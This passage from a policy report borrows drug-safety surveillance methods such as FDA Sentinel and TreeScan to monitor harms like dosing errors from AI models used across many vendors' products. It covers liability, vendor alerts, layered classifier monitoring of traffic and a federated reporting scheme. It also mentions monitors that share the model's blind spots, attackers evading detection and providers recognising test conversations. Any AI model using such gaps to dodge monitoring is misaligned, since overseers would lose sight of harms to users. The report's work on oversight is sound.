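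Drug safety researchers have a fair amount of experience with this method, and the US FDA uses it in Sentinel, its monitoring network. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 44 studies, most of them on vaccines or drugs. One study combined a vaccine maker's spontaneous reports with its batch genealogies, which trace how batches are related. Monitoring AI would need something close to this, since Composer 2 belongs on the same branch as Kimi K2.5, the model it was built from. Li, Gao and colleagues also note that small samples can produce inaccurate alerts when a harm has no background cases.

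The analyst has to draw the tree before the scan, as Sentinel Initiative's *TreeScan Basics* points out. The scan can then find only faults that fit that tree. Products built on five different models might share a faulty safety filter, but a tree arranged by model would put them on five separate branches. Scanning a second tree, arranged by filter or document supplier, could find such a fault if vendors disclosed which ones they used.

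### Who should answer for the harm

There is a good case for holding the vendor responsible for its configuration, since it chose the model, wrote the instructions and knows that its users ask about medicines. If it is liable for harm caused by a bad prompt, it has a reason to test the prompt before release and after each model update. A provider with hundreds of customers cannot check every prompt, and making it liable for them all would push it to refuse medical customers or demand to see their conversations.

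If the vendor must also answer for faults in the model, however, the incentives get worse. Suppose the provider could correct a dosing error for $100,000, and each of 40 vendors could block it with a filter for $10,000. Vendors that bear the cost of the harm will together spend $400,000 on filters, some of which will work badly, while the provider has little reason to look for the cause. Small vendors may not be able to find the problem. The argument for making the provider answer for shared faults is that it can fix them once for everybody.

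Making the provider pay also has drawbacks. The provider may hesitate to investigate, since a confirmed fault would expose it to claims from every vendor's customers. Vendors may become careless if they expect to blame the model for any failure. If the model's weights are free to download, the provider may earn nothing from the product and have no way to fix the vendor's copy.

Dividing responsibility by cause seems fairest, but it gives both the vendor and the model provider a reason to discard evidence. If a vendor deletes its old prompts, they can't be used as evidence against it, and if a provider deletes an old model, nobody can rerun the prompts on it. A rule could presume that the missing prompt or model was at fault unless the company responsible for it can show otherwise. The rule would need a time limit, perhaps a year or two, so that small vendors don't have to store everything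 forever.

Faults that arise only from the combination of model and product are the hardest to assign. One sensible test is which company could have prevented the harm more easily, given what it knew at the time. If the provider's documentation warned against very short medical answers, the vendor should have followed the warning. If a previously safe prompt became dangerous because the provider updated the model without telling anyone, it makes more sense to hold the provider responsible.

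### What the other vendors should be told

Compensation can take years to settle, but the other vendors using M need to know about a fault much sooner. For vaccines, WHO bases the response on the type of cause.

| Finding | WHO's advice for vaccines | Equivalent for a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Defective batch | Find out where the batch went, give instructions on using it, and alert the regulator, the manufacturer and other countries | Alert every vendor on the affected version, with instructions |
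| Error in giving the vaccine | Train staff | Correct the vendor's product, and alert others that use the same prompt or documents |
| Too little evidence | Keep the case in a national database | Keep the case, and ask other vendors to search their logs |
| Coincidence | Explain the finding to the patient, family and community | Explain it to the person who reported and to the vendor |

If the fault occurs only when the model is used in a certain configuration, the provider may not know which vendors use that configuration. It can describe the configuration to all of them and ask them to check.

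The provider should notify vendors before it is certain that the model is at fault. Suppose M's vendors have two million sessions a month, and the fault causes six extra dangerous doses per 10,000 sessions. That is 1,200 a month, or about 40 a day, so about 560 more would occur during two weeks of further testing. The provider could send a short warning once the model is the probable cause, and a fuller account after replay. It would have to send these warnings sparingly, because vendors that receive a false alarm every week will stop reading them.

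A useful notice would include:

- the exact versions affected and the date the problem began;
- the kind of question that triggers the error, with a test that vendors can run on their own products;
- how sure the investigators are, in terms such as "probable" or "possible";
- what to do for now, such as blocking dosing questions or returning to an earlier version;
- where to send further cases.

It does not need to name the vendor whose customers were hurt. Leaving the name out protects that vendor's reputation and makes others more willing to come forward.

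Besides sending warnings, providers can limit how a released model is used. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a company could respond to catastrophic risks from such a model by restricting certain users, capping how often people use the model, turning off features, prohibiting particular uses or withdrawing the model altogether. A dosing error would justify a much narrower response, such as turning off dosing advice until a fix is ready.

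Suddenly restricting a model can also hurt people, such as patients at a hospital that depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers arrange fallback systems with downstream users in advance and reserve the right to restrict the model in their contracts. They also warn that a company that withdraws a model for safety reasons may lose business to less careful competitors. A regulator could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same response from every provider whose model has the fault.

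None of these restrictions can affect copies that vendors have already downloaded. The provider may not know who has them, so it has to publish the notice where developers will see it, such as the weights' download page. Companies that have trained new models from M should test those models too and warn their own customers if the fault is still there.

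## Watching usage directly instead of waiting for reports

Most harmful events never reach a reporting system, and reports may arrive months late. Drug regulators therefore also search medical records for harm, an approach called active surveillance. Companies that host foundation models could search their records in a similar way, and they already search them for other purposes.

### How the FDA searches records it does not hold

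A 2007 law required the FDA to set up active surveillance, and the resulting system, Sentinel, began full operation in 2016, according to FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. Sentinel relies mainly on insurance claims, which can show that a patient collected a drug and later went to hospital.

The FDA does not gather these records in one place. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how a study works:

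1. Each data partner, such as an insurer or a health system, converts its records to a common format.
2. The operations centre writes a program that sets out the question, including which patients, drug and diagnosis to count.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers.
4. The partners send back summary results and keep the patients' records.
5. The centre combines the summaries into a report for the FDA.

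Sentinel had 13 partners in 2024 (Sentinel Initiative, 2024). The Sentinel Initiative reports that by October 2025 their records covered 405 million patients with both drug and medical insurance, and that the partners were still collecting data on 138.7 million of these patients. Some people are counted more than once, because a patient who changes insurer may get a new identifier. Even so, the records cover far more people than the fewer than 2,000 who typically take a standard medicine before Europe approves it.

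The FDA used this approach to check the safety of alosetron, a drug for women with severe irritable bowel syndrome. The drug's maker withdrew it soon after its approval in 2000, amid reports of ischaemic colitis, a bowel injury caused by poor blood flow. The FDA allowed it back in 2002 with restrictions, then relaxed them in 2016 by making training optional for doctors and no longer requiring a special sticker on prescriptions. No new evidence suggested that colitis had become more common, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety when most reactions go unreported. The FDA therefore used Sentinel to measure the rate of colitis among women who started the drug between 2016 and 2020. The rate matched the one already in the product information, and partly on this evidence, the FDA ended the restrictions programme.

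Spontaneous reports could hardly have supported that decision, because they leave out the patients who took the drug and were fine. The FDA can also use Sentinel to follow up a single report. After a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously on a beta-blocker, the agency used Sentinel to study how many children took these drugs and how often they developed low blood sugar. The FDA then added a warning to the whole class of drugs, based on Sentinel and several other sources.

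Sentinel has so far been less useful for finding harms that nobody suspected than for investigating specific concerns. In 2022 the FDA began running tree-based scans on widely used new drugs, and most of the results matched side effects already known from trials. The FDA investigated alerts from two scans further, and closed both cases after a preliminary review.

The FDA often finds Sentinel insufficient for investigating a safety concern, and it records why. Between 2022 and 2024, excluding concerns about pregnancy, it cited a lack of clinical data, such as laboratory results, for 60 concerns and diagnosis codes that could not identify the condition for 43. For nine, it cited the use of medicines bought without a prescription, which leave no insurance claim.

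### What model providers watch now

Providers that host their own models usually check traffic in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screen inputs and outputs as they pass. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine the conversations that the first layer flagged. Other software periodically searches collected logs for failures that the fast checks miss. People review some of the alerts.

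The layers are necessary because serious harm is rare. In the earlier illustration, 200 vendors together handle ten million conversations a month, ten of which are harmful. If the fast classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. If the slower classifier then keeps 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, reviewers get about 108 conversations, which one or two people could read in a week. About eight of those would be harmful.

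This works only if the classifiers are designed to detect the harm in question. Most existing ones check for breaches of the provider's rules, so the provider would need a new classifier to check doses. If that classifier is built on the same model, it may make the same mistake and fail to flag the wrong dose.

Reading a random sample of conversations can reveal faults that no one has built a classifier for, but only common ones. If ten in ten million conversations are harmful, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. Sampling within one subject works better. If eight in 10,000 conversations about medicines contain a dangerous dose, a sample of 5,000 such conversations would contain about four cases.

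Providers can also summarise usage without employees reading the conversations. Software writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details, and groups similar descriptions. Analysts see only the subject and size of each group, and the software hides groups so small that they might identify someone. An unusual pattern, such as a sudden rise in conversations about doubled doses, would be a reason to investigate.

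Most published figures of this sort cover the providers' own products. One example is OpenAI's estimate, cited earlier, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimate in October 2025, so the share amounted to roughly 1.2 million people a week. The figure is valuable, but it does not cover people who have the same conversations in a companion app that another company built on an OpenAI model.

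Sidhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the safety frameworks that 11 AI developers have published. Six explicitly described monitoring outputs, while the other five were vague about it. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA mentioned any way to trace outputs or problems into downstream products. NVIDIA uses a watermark that identifies text as the output of its models. Since May 2025, Microsoft has offered its customers a tool for monitoring their own AI applications. The survey covers only what companies say publicly, so some may do more internally.

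### Faults that people notice first

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services. In Microsoft's other cloud services, customers and engineers reported only 13.7%, and automated monitors detected the rest.

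The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because the services were young. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service.

One monitor in Chen and colleagues' study opens an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. This is a sensible way to detect a broken server, but it misses wrong answers because they don't count as failed calls. Of the severe incidents the study examined in detail, 14.5% involved either a service that ran normally but returned bad output or a content filter that malfunctioned. Users often found these problems, some of which were caused by a faulty processor that made the model write gibberish.

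Most of the incidents involved slow or failed services, and none of these figures measures injuries to users. Monitoring may also have improved since early 2024. But gibberish is one of the easiest bad outputs for software to detect, so monitors that missed it would have been unlikely to catch a dose that was wrong but plausible.

### What a host's logs can and cannot show

Logs are most useful once somebody has found a first case. In the earlier example of a model that misreads dosing instructions, 40 health products had the fault and 60 people were injured, but only 25 of those people reported it. A host that kept the conversations could search all 40 products for the same mistake. It would probably find most of the unreported cases, and many in which the user noticed the error and ignored it. The search would also show which version first made the mistake, whether a fix worked, and which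 vendors had the fault but had received no complaints.

The largest difference from Sentinel is that the host would not know who was hurt. In Sentinel, one person's record can contain both the prescription and the hospital visit. The host can count the people for whom the model's answer recommended a second tablet, but not those who took it. That count may also be too high, because a vendor's filter may have blocked some answers before users saw them.

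Some customers' conversations are not in the logs. Amazon's Bedrock service has a setting under which it stores nothing, and hospitals and banks have the most reason to choose such terms. Suppose a model handles two million conversations about medicines a month, and the host does not store 1.6 million of them. A search of the logs would cover only a fifth of the conversations. Multiplying the number of harmful conversations found by five would give an unreliable estimate of the total, since the stored conversations may come mostly from fitness apps and the missing ones from hospitals.

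A host could still run a classifier on those customers' traffic as it passes and keep only a count of the faults it detects, if their contracts allow it. The count would cover only faults the host already knew about. If someone discovered a new fault in June, the host could not search for it in conversations from March, because it would not have kept them.

No central record exists of how people use models that vendors run from downloaded weights. O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework for correcting released models to models whose developer still controls access. They also list problems with monitoring hosted models, including too much data and attackers who learn to avoid detection. Evasion matters less for ordinary product faults, because ordinary users, such as a pharmacy's customers, are not trying to hide their questions.

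### What European rules require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of active surveillance. According to Standard Intelligence, it requires the vendor of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data about the system throughout its lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources.

The monitoring duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026). Like the duty to report incidents, it will apply to few systems until the postponed high-risk rules start. Some details are also unsettled. In its November 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to drop a standard monitoring plan for all vendors, according to a Council of the EU document. A draft European standard on logging,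 *prEN 18229-1*, has a clause on which events a system should record for monitoring.

Article 72 would make each vendor watch its own product more carefully, but 40 vendors using one model would still run 40 separate monitoring systems.

Model providers have a separate commitment if they sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Measure 3.5 of the code says that they will monitor their most powerful models after release, to check whether the "systemic risk" is still acceptable. The code gives examples of methods they should consider:

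- feedback from users and anonymous reporting channels;
- watching public forums, social media and software repositories;
- analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
- information about customers who break the rules of use;
- monitoring reasoning that the model does not show to outsiders.

Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators enough free access to the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe enough. A provider that sells its own products must monitor the model inside them. The measure does not require this for other companies' products, so OpenAI would have to monitor its model in ChatGPT but not in a vendor's tutoring app. A dosing error that injures 60 people may not count as a systemic risk.

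### Joining the records

Stein and colleagues divide the information needed to monitor AI after release into three kinds, which different organisations hold.

| Kind of data | Examples | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Number of requests by industry or region | Usually model hosts |
| Application usage | What people use a product for, and how often it uses tools such as web search | Usually vendors |
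| Impact and incidents | Injuries, near misses, effects on jobs | Incident reports, surveys and public statistics |

They argue that governments should connect these, because usage figures alone show only that a model is popular, and incidents alone show only that something went wrong. Sentinel suggests a way to connect them without putting everyone's conversations in one database. No such system exists for AI, but one could work like this:

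1. **Agree on definitions.** A neutral body decides with hosts and vendors what counts as a conversation about medicines, a dangerous dose and an injury, and how to write a model's version.
2. **Send the same query to every host.** The host runs it on its own logs and returns weekly totals for each model version: conversations about medicines, and dangerous doses among them.
3. **Ask vendors for complaints.** Each vendor sends the number of suspected injuries, with the request identifier for each conversation if it has one.
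4. **Match complaints to versions.** The neutral body passes the identifiers to the host, which returns only the model version. The vendor does not need to know the version, and the host does not see the complaint.
5. **Compare the rates.** If one version stands out, the body asks for the conversations behind the numbers, with suitable protection for users, and starts replaying them.

Hosts should be able to supply the basic totals fairly easily. Sentinel works because insurers already kept claims records to pay bills, and hosts that charge for usage must also record which customer used which model. Finding the conversations about medicines would take extra work.

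Suppose that in one month the neutral body gets these results.

| | Model M, version 1 | Model M, version 2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about medicines (hosts) | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Dangerous doses in the logs (hosts) | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| Suspected injuries (vendors) | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Dangerous doses per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Suspected injuries per 100,000 conversations | 1 | 6 | 1 |

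Version 2 has eight times the usual rate of dangerous doses. It also has six suspected injuries, compared with the one expected at the usual rate. Six or more would happen by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 such months. The six complaints may have gone to six different vendors, none of which would have had a reason to suspect the model.

Logs and complaints are also useful when they don't match. If the logs showed many dangerous doses but vendors received few complaints, filters might be blocking the answers, or users might be ignoring them. If complaints rose but the logs looked normal, the log query might be missing the error, or a vendor's software might be changing correct answers into wrong ones.

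These comparisons are still weaker than Sentinel's because they mostly use totals for groups. If hospitals upgraded to version 2 first, users of version 2 would be sicker than users of version 1 and more likely to come to harm from the same mistake. Separate totals for each vendor would help. Volunteers who agree to share both their chatbot conversations and their medical records would provide better data, but much less of it. Stein and colleagues mention donated data as one way to study usage with consent.

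Vendors that run downloaded models would have to answer both halves of the query themselves. Large vendors could probably do this, but for small ones the neutral body might have to settle for complaints and a rough estimate of usage.

### Objections

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell their doctor, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Returning only totals, and leaving out very small ones, greatly reduces this danger, but it does not help someone who objects to software reading the conversation at all. Hosts that already scan traffic for abuse would be using the scan for an additional purpose that users never agreed to, so vendors should tell them about it. It would also be reasonable to limit queries to a short public list of serious harms, so that the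 system cannot gradually become a way to watch what people say.

Companies will also worry about revealing trade secrets through their usage totals. The neutral body could keep the raw totals confidential and publish only rates. Keeping everything secret would be risky, though. Stein and colleagues warn that where governments have promised full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. Sentinel publishes the results of its drug safety analyses and much of the code, so outsiders can check the work without seeing any patient's record.

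Someone also has to pay for the monitoring. The FDA funds Sentinel's operations centre, which the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads, according to the Sentinel Initiative. Even this established system has had trouble settling its funding. In a meeting with the agency, drug companies questioned whether a proposed funding model would last, according to the FDA. If AI companies paid for the monitoring directly, they might favour a cheap and undemanding version. Charging them a levy that goes to the neutral body, without giving them a say over its queries, would partly avoid this problem.

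Sentinel took about nine years to get from the law to full operation, and an AI version that tried to cover everything could take as long. Starting with a few large hosts and two or three easily defined harms would be more sensible. Participation could be voluntary at first. Stein and colleagues point out that payment companies already give aggregated data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, and that a 2017 law lets the office require data from businesses when it needs to.

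Finally, many hosts would be judging their own models. Sentinel's partners are insurers and health systems, which did not make the drugs and have no reason to hide side effects. A provider that hosts its own model has a reason to find few faults in it. A cloud company that hosts other companies' models has less of a conflict of interest, although it also earns money from them.

The provider has less discretion if the neutral body writes the queries. The body could also test the answers by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending 100 conversations that it knows contain a dangerous dose. If the provider's search finds 60 of them, it is probably catching between 50% and 69% of such cases. The true number of dangerous doses for version 2, reported as 80, would then probably be between about 115 and 160. The test conversations would have to look like real ones, or the provider could learn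 to recognise them and search them more carefully.
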